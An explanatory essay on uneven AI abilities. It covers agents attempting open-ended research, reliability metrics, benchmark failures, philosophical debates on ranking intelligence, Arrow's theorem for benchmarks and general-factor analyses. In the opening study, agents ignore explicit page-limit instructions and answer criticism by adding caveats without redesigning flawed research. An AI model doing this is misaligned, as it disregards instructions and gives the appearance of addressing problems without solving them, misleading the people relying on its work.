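In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compared abilities that belong to the same job. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a table of data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power and full internet access. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a submission to a leading conference.

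The agents did the engineering with human help on only one software bug. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faults in their computing environment. One agent fixed four rented machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The two agents proposed sensible hypotheses, close to the authors' own initial ones, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model and, when those failed, concluded that no such signal could work, which one of the authors called a "huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

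The agents had AI reviewers assess their drafts, and the reviewers found many of the problems that the human authors later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. Kirgis and colleagues see a gap between the ability to judge research and the ability to produce it. They add that the AI reviewers may simply have been harsh, since there was no good paper for them to accept.

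Many capable human programmers could not write a publishable research paper in six days, and the original researchers had worked on their questions for months. Succeeding at engineering but failing at research is therefore not by itself unusual for a human. Some of the smaller failures are stranger. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, although the agents had explicit instructions to respect it, and a person who can repair a crashing server can usually keep to a page limit.

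The pattern also surprised the researchers. Before seeing the results, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. These people work on AI research, evaluation and policy, so their mistake suggests even specialists find it hard to predict which parts of a job an agent can do.

The study covers only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software produced nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that the failures came from one model or its software.

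### Weakness and unreliability

A system that fails at a task may be unable to do it, or may succeed only some of the time. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) uses two measures that help distinguish these cases. Pass@4 is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in four attempts, and mean@4 is its average success over the four. After experts corrected the physics problems, GPT-5.6 Sol had a pass@4 above 90% on every set, but according to the paper, mean@4 is the better guide to how reliable a single attempt is.

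Pass@4 and mean@4 can differ greatly. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. It will solve about 94% of problems at least once in four attempts, because 1 − 0.5<sup>4</sup> = 0.9375. Another model solves 94% of the problems on every attempt and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@4 of 94%, but the first has a mean@4 of 50% and the second has a mean@4 of 94%.

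METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's agents in July, applies a similar idea to longer tasks. It estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. A model might have a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 40 minutes. Someone who can check its work and try again might give it four-hour tasks, but someone who needs the first attempt to be right should choose much shorter ones.

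Even these figures don't distinguish between tasks a model can't do and tasks it does unreliably. A model would have a 50% success rate on four-hour tasks if it always succeeded at half of them and always failed at the rest, or if it succeeded at each one half the time. Only repeated attempts at the same task can distinguish these two cases.

The car-wash question shows that a model can also fail at a task it is able to do, depending on the surrounding text. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times without further instructions, and it never recommended driving, the correct answer. When Jo told it to set out the situation and the task before answering, it was right 85% of the time. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested the same kind of instruction on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly all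 100 times. When the instruction was inside a longer prompt written for a commercial product, the model was right in none of 20 attempts, and with a variant of that prompt it was right in six of 20.

Some apparent model failures are caused by errors in the test. In the physics study, experts found that benchmark errors accounted for 63% of the supposed model errors they examined. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 solved all five "trivial" examples of a puzzle called Solo, none of the five "easy" ones, all five "normal" ones and four of the five "hard" ones. It wrote far less on the easy puzzles than on the normal ones, so it may have stopped too soon. With only five examples, the easy set could also be faulty, so it may need a similar check.

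### Failures that later models have overcome

Some well-known failures have disappeared in newer models. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 no marks for working with letters, such as finding the one missing from "do_r", but gave GPT-5 full marks. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of human-written puzzles, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 74.8% of the main test set and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66.1%. Sol did best on wordplay, riddles and rhymes, solving 84% to 86%, although earlier models had trouble with the letters and sounds of words. Ciphers remained among the hardest puzzles for nearly every model.

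Failures on the altered riddles may also be disappearing. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 48% of the versions without a trick, and its successor Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 91%, so this failure is not inevitable in language models. The car-wash results above come from models that are no longer the newest, so they don't show whether the models of autumn 2026 still fail. Altered instructions still lower some models' scores. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both lost more than a tenth of their scores on the software tasks of Xu and colleagues.

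Progress on one task can come with worse performance on another. *CheeseBench* (2026) adapts rodent experiments for language models. In one, a maze where the model has to keep track of what it has already done, the best freely downloadable model succeeded in 10% of trials and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in all of them. In another, a smaller downloadable model succeeded 95% of the time, but most of the leading models succeeded only 10% to 40% of the time. The paper suggests that the leading models were more cautious about acting early, so they ran out of steps before they had learned what to do.

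Moravec's paradox has also weakened. In *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), general-purpose agents controlled robots directly, without special training for the tasks. They completed 75% of the tasks in which no action failed and 40% of those in which one or two actions failed, so they could often recover from a mistake. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. On tasks such as finding a block of the right colour or shape, all four scored at least 0.85 out of 1.

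But this ability is fragile. The models had looked almost equally good under normal conditions, but when the researchers degraded the camera images, for instance by dropping frames or covering a lens, Sol's score fell by 0.77, Astra's by 0.32, Argon's by 0.26 and Opus's by 0.20.

Vision was still a severe weakness of AI systems in the summer of 2026. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 85 visual problems, including counting faces and connected shapes. Three people got 96% right on average. GPT-5.5 got 11%, and Claude Fable 5, which is strong at reasoning and programming, got under 4%. Newer models may do better, as they have on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on that test, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

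### Why the abilities are uneven

One explanation is the distribution of the training data. A model trained on many copies of a famous riddle may learn to answer any similar question as if it contained the same trick. Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests that the training data included many of the earlier problems. The car-wash studies also fit this explanation. When the researchers hid or contradicted the distance, every model moved towards driving, so the distance was biasing the models towards the wrong answer. But the experiment does not show where in training they learned to give it so much weight.

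More data may not be enough to make these models generalize well. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who says that they "generalize dramatically worse than people" and calls the problem fundamental. Gemini's riddle scores improved, which shows that developers can fix particular failures but doesn't show whether the models now handle new kinds of change better.

Developers also train models on tasks whose results a program can check, such as writing code that runs. Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have beaten human experts at several research tasks with a fixed numerical score, such as training small language models efficiently. The same kind of agent did badly when it had to decide what would count as an answer. This is consistent with training on checkable tasks driving progress, but open-ended research may simply be harder. None of these studies compared otherwise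 identical models trained with and without checkable tasks.

Tokenisation explains a much narrower range of errors. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words, so a model does not directly receive the letters in a word. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute GPT-4's failure with letters to this. GPT-5's full marks show that a model can overcome the difficulty, and tokenisation is unlikely to explain errors about car washes or research design.

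A missing long-term memory would explain why a model cannot recall yesterday's conversation. Developers often make up for it by giving the model a very long text, such as a complete set of program files. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they are expensive and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. The agents in the research study drifted from their instructions over several days, but they kept a written log, and the study did not test whether better memory would have helped. Missing memory cannot explain the failures on the riddles or the car wash question, because everything the model needs is in the question or is common knowledge.

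Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, offer a broader account that includes memory. Some brain functions shape what people do but are hard to infer from their behaviour alone. Examples are remembering particular events, monitoring one's own thinking and learning throughout life. Models that learn from records of human behaviour, such as text, would then get little training in these functions. Mineault and colleagues also argue that current benchmarks hardly measure them, which would make the gaps easy to miss.

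Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, try to describe mathematically how training produces uneven abilities. Training makes a limited number of adjustments to a model, and abilities that contribute little to the training score receive little of that effort. They prove that concentrated effort leads to uneven gains, but this is unsurprising because they assume that an ability's gain roughly follows its share of the effort. They have not tested the theory on real models.

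Differences between developers' models suggest that a model's strengths depend partly on how it was trained. Mathur and colleagues asked 30 versions of older models for as many distinct ideas as possible on general and scientific questions. Models that did well on one set tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.76, but their ranking differed between the two. OpenAI's models were relatively stronger on general questions and Anthropic's on scientific ones. One would not expect this difference between companies if all language models had the same gaps because of how such systems work. Mathur and colleagues think different training data or designs are the likely reason, but they did not test either.

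## When can two uneven systems be ranked at all?

If one system is better at mathematics and another at reading maps, it may not be clear which is more intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such questions often have no answer. They reject what they call the linear model of intelligence, which places every intelligent being at least roughly on a single scale. On that model, a chess program is below us because it does so little, AGI is about level with us, and superintelligence is far above us.

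Like Legg and Hutter, Chilson and Schwitzgebel think of general intelligence as success at many goals in many environments. To turn this into one number, someone would have to sort all possible tasks into types, weight each type, measure a system's performance at each, and combine the results, perhaps with a penalty for being hopeless at something important. Every step involves choices, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no non-arbitrary way to make them. If one scoring model puts a system's intelligence at 3.56, there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different figure.

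Using people as the standard does not solve the problem, in their view. Humans learn languages easily but reason poorly about abstract propositions, and they can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. It is also unclear which abilities belong together. Working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it seems to have little in common with solving verbal puzzles. A measure that left out vision would ignore a large part of what human minds do, but including it would mean deciding how much weight to give it.

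They propose describing minds by how much they resemble ours. "Familiar intelligence" resembles typical human intelligence, and "strange intelligence" does not. A system is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do, and inwardly familiar if it also works as we do. A dog's intelligence is mostly more familiar to us than an octopus's, and AI is stranger than either. A very strange system may also be very capable, because strangeness is not a level of intelligence. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) attributes a similar view to the AI researcher Pachocki, who calls advanced AI an "alien mind" and denies that machine and human intelligence can be compared directly on a single scale.

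Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the linear model to explain why critics make so much of a single absurd mistake, such as an image classifier labelling a strawberry a toy poodle. If intelligence were linear, they argue, one such mistake would show that the system was nowhere near our level. But that conclusion requires tasks to have a fixed order of difficulty as well as a single scale, as in the high jump, where anyone who can clear 1.8 metres can clear 1.2 metres. School averages also put students on a single scale, yet a student with an excellent average may still fail geography. Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the real riddles it was given, so its later failures on riddles with the trick removed are good evidence against a fixed order of difficulty, but they don't rule out ranking systems by an average.

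### Savant systems

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider. Her *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024) describes a "Standard View" of AI progress, in which machines first reach AGI and then quickly improve themselves into superintelligence. AGI here means matching a normal human's cognitive abilities so closely that no one could tell the two apart by their behaviour. Schneider calls this "strict AGI" and thinks AI may never pass through this stage.

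Her reason is that chatbots already far exceed people in some respects. They can write a ten-page paper in seconds and draw on much of the internet to answer a question. They also have faults that normal adults mostly lack, such as making up facts and agreeing with whatever the user believes. Even if developers fixed all these faults, the chatbots would still not be strict AGIs, because nobody would deliberately slow them down to match a person. Schneider calls systems with this mixture of extreme abilities and serious deficits "savant systems", and she uses "hyperintelligence" for a category that includes both savant systems and superintelligences.

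A savant system and a person are each better at something, so neither dominates the other and they are unranked. Schneider's superintelligence, which outsmarts people in every possible way, dominates them. This is a stricter standard than Bostrom's "virtually all domains". Schneider also warns that people waiting for a machine that behaves just like a human may overlook one that is already more capable than they are in ways that matter, and this warning doesn't depend on the terminology.

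Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree about strict AGI but distinguish matching the human pattern of abilities from reaching the human level overall. If intelligence were linear, a machine on its way to superintelligence would have to reach that level, though not necessarily match the pattern, just as climbers on different paths to a summit must all pass the three-quarter mark. They object to their own analogy because intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

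Häggström also treats intelligence as multidimensional, and says in a footnote that increasing an agent's intelligence means increasing it along at least one dimension without decreasing it along any other. An agent that improves in this way dominates its earlier self, so this definition needs no weights.

The footnote is about changes to a single agent, but even then the test cannot rank many upgrades. If a new version of a model is much better at programming but slightly worse at spelling, Häggström's definition does not count the change as an increase in intelligence.

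### How the weights and the rule decide the order

Suppose system A scores 90 on a first task and 30 on a second, and system B scores 60 and 70. Neither dominates the other. If the first task has weight *w* and the second has the rest, A has the higher weighted mean when

90*w* + 30(1 − *w*) > 60*w* + 70(1 − *w*).

This simplifies to 30*w* > 40(1 − *w*), so A leads only if *w* is more than 4/7, or about 57%. The table shows the results under four aggregation rules.

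| Rule | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean with equal weights | 60 | 65 | B |
| Mean with two-thirds of the weight on the first task | 70 | 63.3 | A |
| Lowest score | 30 | 60 | B |
| Highest score | 90 | 70 | A |

Each rule suits some purpose. Someone hiring a pilot should care about the lowest score, because a pilot who flies well but cannot land is no use. Someone who already has a system for the second task should choose A, since B's advantage there would be wasted. But if someone asks which system is more intelligent with no purpose in mind, we have no reason to choose one rule over another.

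Equal weights are not neutral either, because the ranking they produce depends on how the tests are marked. If the second test were marked out of 50 instead of 100, A would score 90 and 15, and B would score 60 and 35. A would now lead by 52.5 to 47.5 on the plain mean. Halving the second test's marks has the same effect as halving its weight, even though nobody has decided that the task matters less. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, raise this problem for AI tests, where one task with widely spread scores can largely determine the average. They add that a point may be harder to gain on one test than on another even if their scales are similar, in which case an average rewards progress on the easier test.

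### A rough order with vague weights

Even if all this is right, many pairs of systems may still have an order. We may not know exactly how much chess matters to general intelligence but be confident that it counts for less than half. We can rank one system above another without choosing a weighting if every plausible weighting puts it higher, and leave the pair unranked if plausible weightings give different orders. Bostrom seems to have had something like this in mind in 2014, when he wrote that the best AI was far below the human baseline "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability".

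People who would give the first task between 30% and 50% of the weight can agree that system B is ahead of system A, but people who would give it between 40% and 70% cannot agree on an order. The wider the range of acceptable weights, the fewer pairs we can rank. If any positive weights are acceptable, we can rank one system above another only if it dominates the other, because otherwise someone could put nearly all the weight on a task where the other system does better.

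The chess engine and the adult from the first section are easy to rank. The engine leads by 6 points at chess and trails by 8 at finding its way across a city, so it ranks higher only if chess has more than 4/7 of the total weight. That threshold stays the same if we add other tasks on which the engine scores 0 and the adult averages 8. Hardly anyone thinks chess is more than half of intelligence, so the adult ranks higher.

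Chilson and Schwitzgebel come close to accepting this. They grant that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrow compared with us "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". But they object that the tasks people list are a tiny, self-serving selection from all possible tasks. They point out that humans would fail at almost everything in the deep sea or at the centre of a star.

However, such tasks don't help the chess engine, because it would fail at them too, and a task on which both systems score zero adds nothing to either total. To overtake the adult, the engine would need many tasks at which it does well and the adult does badly, but it has very few outside chess. A dolphin has many more, since it can find objects by echolocation and communicate under water, and so does a language model. Whether such a mind ranks above or below a person depends on how much those tasks count,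 and plausible weightings could easily give different rankings.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel have a strong case that no single number is the correct measure of general intelligence, but some pairs of uneven systems may still have a non-arbitrary order. To show that a particular pair has no such order, they would need two plausible measures that rank the pair in opposite ways. Such measures are easy to find for a person and a dolphin, but very hard to find for a person and a chess engine.

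### How often one system dominates another

Dominance avoids the dispute about weights, but it may be rare. Suppose two systems take *d* tests, ties are impossible, and each system has an even chance of winning each test, independently of the others. The chance that the first system wins them all is (1/2)<sup>*d*</sup>. The second system has the same chance, so the probability that either one dominates is

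2 × (1/2)<sup>*d*</sup> = 2<sup>1−*d*</sup>.

If abilities were unrelated, the chance that one of two systems beats the other on every test would be 50% with two tests, 6.25% with five, and about 0.2% with ten. Almost any two systems would therefore be unranked on a reasonably long list of tasks.

In practice, one system is often better than another at most things. We can represent this by supposing that A's lead on each test is a common gap *g* plus some noise. The noise is different for each test and follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with standard deviation *σ*. A wins a given test with probability Φ(*g*/*σ*), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. It wins all *d* tests with probability

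Φ(*g*/*σ*)<sup>*d*</sup>.

| Gap, in standard deviations of the noise | A wins one test | A dominates on 10 tests | A dominates on 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | practically never |
| 0.5 | 69% | 2.5% | practically never |
| 1 | 84% | 18% | practically never |
| 2 | 97.7% | 79% | 10% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99% | 87% |

A moderate gap therefore rarely produces dominance. With a gap of half a standard deviation, B will typically win about three of the ten tests, even though A has a real advantage on all of them. The average reveals that advantage much more reliably, since A has the higher mean about 94% of the time over ten tests and almost always over 100. Adding tests makes dominance less likely and the average more reliable. A lack of dominance between two systems is therefore weak evidence that neither is better overall.

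That conclusion depends on there being a common gap. If A is better at half the abilities we care about and B at the other half, the average will still produce a winner, but the winner will depend on how many tests of each kind are included. Whether a general factor underlies the scores of AI systems is a separate question.

Some of the noise may be measurement error, such as luck on a small set of questions. Repeating the tests would reduce that error, and A might turn out to dominate B after all. But some of the noise may be real differences in what the two systems can do, as with the models that failed the car-wash question every time, and more testing would only confirm those differences.

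### Successive models and contemporary models

When two models are released years apart, the newer one often does at least as well on nearly every test. GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains, as we would expect from the calculation when the gap is large and the tests are few. A longer and more detailed list of tests would probably include some exceptions. For instance, on one of the tasks adapted from rodent experiments, a small downloadable model beat most of the leading models.

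Leading models of the same date are usually much closer. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. But the research organisation Epoch AI reported that Astra had solved two of the Erdős problems in its FrontierMath collection, while Fable had solved none. Neither model dominates the other on these two tests.

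Ranking them by a total requires deciding how many exam points a solved problem is worth. Astra trails by 7.8 points and leads by two problems, so it ranks higher only if each problem is worth more than 3.9 points. It is hard to see what would make 5 the correct figure rather than 3. The evidence for the two leads also differs. OpenAI reported the exam lead in its own table and had no reason to inflate a competitor's score, but a lead of two problems could easily be luck.

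Newer models show the same pattern. GPT-6.1 Sol did better than Claude Opus 5.5 on the human-written puzzles, but poor camera images lowered its robotics score far more than Claude's. A company choosing a model for a warehouse robot could reasonably rank the two in the opposite order from a company choosing one to write crosswords.

### Combining tests by vote

Because averages depend on how each test is marked, some researchers ignore the marks and use only the order of the models on each test. The tests then act as voters, like the environments in Alexander's method, so Arrow's impossibility theorem applies to AI benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Zhang and Hardt adapt the theorem to prove that no benchmark based only on rankings can meet all four of these conditions:

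- No single task always decides the overall order.
- If every task puts model X above model Y, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how each task orders those two models.
- The method gives a ranking whatever the tasks' individual rankings are, with at least three tasks and three models.

The third condition is the one that usually fails. Many benchmarks rank models by "win rate", which is how often a model beats a randomly chosen competitor on a randomly chosen task. In Zhang and Hardt's example, three models take nine tasks. The first and second models each win ten of their head-to-head comparisons and the third wins seven, so the first two tie. Then a fourth model joins. It loses to the second model on all nine tasks but beats the first on three. The second model now leads the first by 19 wins to 16, although neither has changed and they still rank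 in the same order on every task.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect among real, mostly older models. It used results from MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, to rank models by their average position on accuracy, speed and length of output. In world history, Claude 3 Opus was third out of 15 and GPT-3.5 was fifth. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, put GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two, only Claude dropped in the speed ranking. In 44 of the 57 subjects, adding a model could reverse the order of two others in this way.

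A majority vote between each pair of models avoids this problem but can go round in a circle. These are the results for formal logic, where higher accuracy is better and lower time and length are better:

| Model | Accuracy | Time in seconds | Output length in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, so a majority vote across the three measures gives no consistent order. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects when they searched through combinations of accuracy and efficiency measures. Two of the three measures, time and length, are about efficiency, which many people would not count as intelligence, so these figures may overstate how often cycles would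 occur in a ranking of abilities alone.

Arrow's theorem covers every possible combination of rankings, but real tests may never produce the troublesome ones. *Beyond Arrow* examines several patterns that rule out cycles. The simplest is "single-peakedness", which means that the models can be placed in a row so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. If the row runs from small models to large ones, for example, small models might rank highest on speed, large ones on accuracy, and medium-sized ones on some third measure. Majority voting then gives a consistent order. This pattern held for every subject in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures checked, or about 41%.

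A consistent order of this kind shows only that the measures' disagreements have enough structure for a vote to settle them. It is not evidence that the models differ in a single ability. In the example, the row arranges the models by size, and the measures disagree about which end is better.

### What averages have to give up

Arrow's theorem does not apply to averages, because they use the size of each model's lead, not just which model is ahead. Zhang and Hardt therefore tested averages by experiment. On seven benchmarks, they simulated replacing some of the correct answers in a task's answer key with random ones. This should not change the models' order on that task, but it brings their scores closer together, which in effect gives the task less weight.

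Zhang and Hardt then compared how far the overall ranking could move with how much the order of the models differed between tasks. The correlation was 0.96 on one measure of movement and 0.77 on another. The correlations were lower, at 0.61 and 0.50, for eleven benchmarks based on win rates, which they tested by adding models. They conclude that there is a trade-off between a benchmark's diversity and its stability. This is an empirical finding about existing benchmarks, not a consequence of Arrow's theorem.

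If models rank in the same order on every task, the better of any two dominates the other, and changing the tasks' weights can't reverse their order. But a set of tasks that always produce the same ranking is little better than a single task, and we can't use it to learn whether a system's abilities are uneven.

Zhang and Hardt looked at the top 100 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six very different tests. Even when they kept at least half of the correct answers in every test, so that no test could count more than twice as much as another, they could reverse 13% of all pairs and move one model by about 45 places. The other 87% kept their order under that change, but another change might reverse different pairs, so the share that keeps its order under every such weighting is probably lower. A rough order still seems to survive moderate disagreement about weights, though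 it would be unwise to trust the exact position of any one model.

The choice of rule also affects how broad a system's abilities must be for it to rank first. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it at the top of a leaderboard, assuming that the training helps only on those tasks. On a benchmark of 24 difficult tasks taken by 4,507 models, the typical model needed training on 13 tasks if the leaderboard used the mean, 12 if it used the median or majority votes, and 22 if it used win rates. On MMLU, which has 57 subjects, the typical figures were 16 subjects for the mean and 44.5 for win rates.

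The study is about cheating, but it is also relevant to narrow systems. When models are ranked by mean score, a model can offset weak results on nearly half the tasks with large leads on the rest. Win rates give no extra credit for a large lead, so a model has to do well on almost every task. Someone who thinks general intelligence requires breadth has a reason to prefer win rates, but with win rates, unlike mean scores, adding an irrelevant competitor can reverse the order of two models.

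### Calling a system general without ranking it

Perhaps we can decide whether a system has general intelligence without ranking it against people. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that the best language models already have it. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they define general intelligence as having both breadth, or abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, or strong performance within those domains. They don't require a system to be perfect, master every task or work like a human brain, because no person knows everything and the brain is only one way to build a mind.

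This is partly a reply to arguments from jaggedness. People are uneven too, with false memories and biases, but nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Chen and colleagues think we should treat a language model's invented facts the same way. They add that an octopus can control its eight arms independently, which people can't do, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent.

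Chen and colleagues use three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence instead of a single test. The first includes basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The second includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several domains, and competent creative and practical reasoning. They hold that current models meet the first two tiers. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because few people achieve it.

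Hendrycks and colleagues reached a different conclusion about GPT-5, largely because their rule does not let strength elsewhere make up for a missing long-term memory. Chen and colleagues ask for broad and strong performance, which a system can show despite a serious gap. Schneider's position is between the two, since she counts chatbots as general intelligences but not as strict AGIs.

The comparison with human unevenness is partly fair. If any unevenness made a system narrow, people would be narrow too, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that every intelligence is narrow in some ways. They would object to using people as the standard, but Chen and colleagues need only the weaker claim that the abilities people have are enough for general intelligence.

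The tiers are a more doubtful part of the argument. Johnson describes them as the way we already judge general intelligence in people. This works well with people because someone who wins a medal in mathematics can almost certainly also remember yesterday's conversation and count the faces in a picture, so we don't need to test those abilities separately. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that a high score on an IQ test does not show that a machine has the abilities that usually go with it in people. The evidence Chen and colleagues cite is much broader than an IQ test, so it supports a much broader conclusion. But how much we can infer from it about untested abilities depends on whether strengths go together in AI systems as they do in people.

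## Does the correlation between test scores show a general ability?

The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people's scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, so someone who does well on one tends to do well on the rest. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Spearman proposed that a single quantity, "general intelligence" or *g*, explained it. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the pattern holds across many sets of tests, populations and cultures, and that measures of *g* from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95.

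If AI systems' scores follow the same pattern, ranking them on a single scale is more reasonable. We could also expect a system that does well on some tests to do well on others it hasn't taken.

### Extracting a general factor

A general factor is the single dimension that explains most of the shared variation in a set of scores. The simplest way to look for one is principal component analysis. Researchers first rescale each test so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, which makes the total variance of K tests equal to K. They then find the weighted sum of the tests that varies most across subjects, with the squared weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance divided by K is the share of the total variance it explains. In human tests the share is typically 40% to 60%. Factor analysis, a related method, first sets aside the variation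 specific to each test.

If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation *r*, the best weights are equal, and the variance of the weighted sum is 1 + (K − 1)*r*. So

share = (1 + (K − 1)*r*) / K.

The share depends on the number of tests as well as on how strongly they correlate. If *r* is 0.5, the share is 75% for two tests, 62.5% for four and 55% for ten. Even four uncorrelated tests would give a share of 25%.

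The formula can be checked against Krakauer's results for language models. He used four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming, and grouped the models into periods by release date.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share Krakauer reports | Share from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 79% |
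| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 92.5% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 57% |

The formula fits the first three periods almost exactly. In the last period, the correlations were probably very unequal. The first component can then put more weight on the tests that correlate strongly with each other, so the formula gives only a minimum.

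### What researchers have found in AI models

According to Krakauer, Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 large language models on 12 benchmarks in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation. They called it a sign of "achievement" rather than intelligence because it resembled crystallized intelligence, the use of what one has already learned. They found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new kinds of problem.

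Newer models show the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) factor-analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variation, and every benchmark correlated with it at more than 0.76.

They then gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people: finding the missing piece of a pattern, searching boxes for hidden tokens without needless rechecking, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. The models' overall scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on ordinary benchmarks, so the general factor seems to extend to unfamiliar material.

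However, the picture version of the pattern test had a correlation of only 0.09 with the benchmark average. It had a correlation of 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another set of abstract visual puzzles, among the six models with scores on both. This suggests that the models differ in a visual ability that the benchmark average doesn't measure. But the samples are tiny. With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.6 to 0.7.

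Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the possible scores were missing. Among eight of the benchmarks, every pair had enough models in common to compare, and all 28 correlations were positive. Nineteen models had complete scores on five benchmarks (the four in the table plus one of graduate-level science), and the first component accounted for 90% of the variation in those scores.

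These shares are higher than in human studies, but we can't conclude that AI abilities are more unified than ours. A sample that runs from weak old models to strong new ones will produce high correlations between almost any two tests, just as a sample of people from toddlers to adults would. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives this warning about its own figures, a typical correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds and 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind.

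Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time by fitting a straight line to the scores on each of the five benchmarks by release date, and keeping only how far each model was above or below the line. All ten correlations stayed positive, and the share fell from 90% to 77%. So the general factor isn't just a result of later models being better at everything, although progress over time does make it look stronger.

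### Has the general factor weakened?

The fall from 92% to 64% in Krakauer's table coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. He suggests that developers all used much the same methods until early 2024 and then began to specialise.

The last figure is very weak evidence, because it comes from only four models. Krakauer shuffled the scores on each benchmark among the models 10,000 times, which destroys any real correlation, and measured how much of the variance the first component explained by chance. With seven models and four benchmarks, it explained 64% or more in one of every twenty shuffles. Chance correlations are usually stronger with fewer models, so four models could easily show a share of 64% even if their abilities were unrelated. Krakauer says he cannot apply the test to the last period, and calls the result descriptive.

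The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is based on eight models in the first period and seven in the second. In both periods the first component was much larger than chance would produce, but Krakauer does not test whether the difference between the periods could be due to chance. With eight models, a measured correlation of 0.90 between two benchmarks is compatible with a true correlation of anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98. When he added the models one at a time in order of release, instead of separating the periods, the first component's share on these four benchmarks never fell below 90%.

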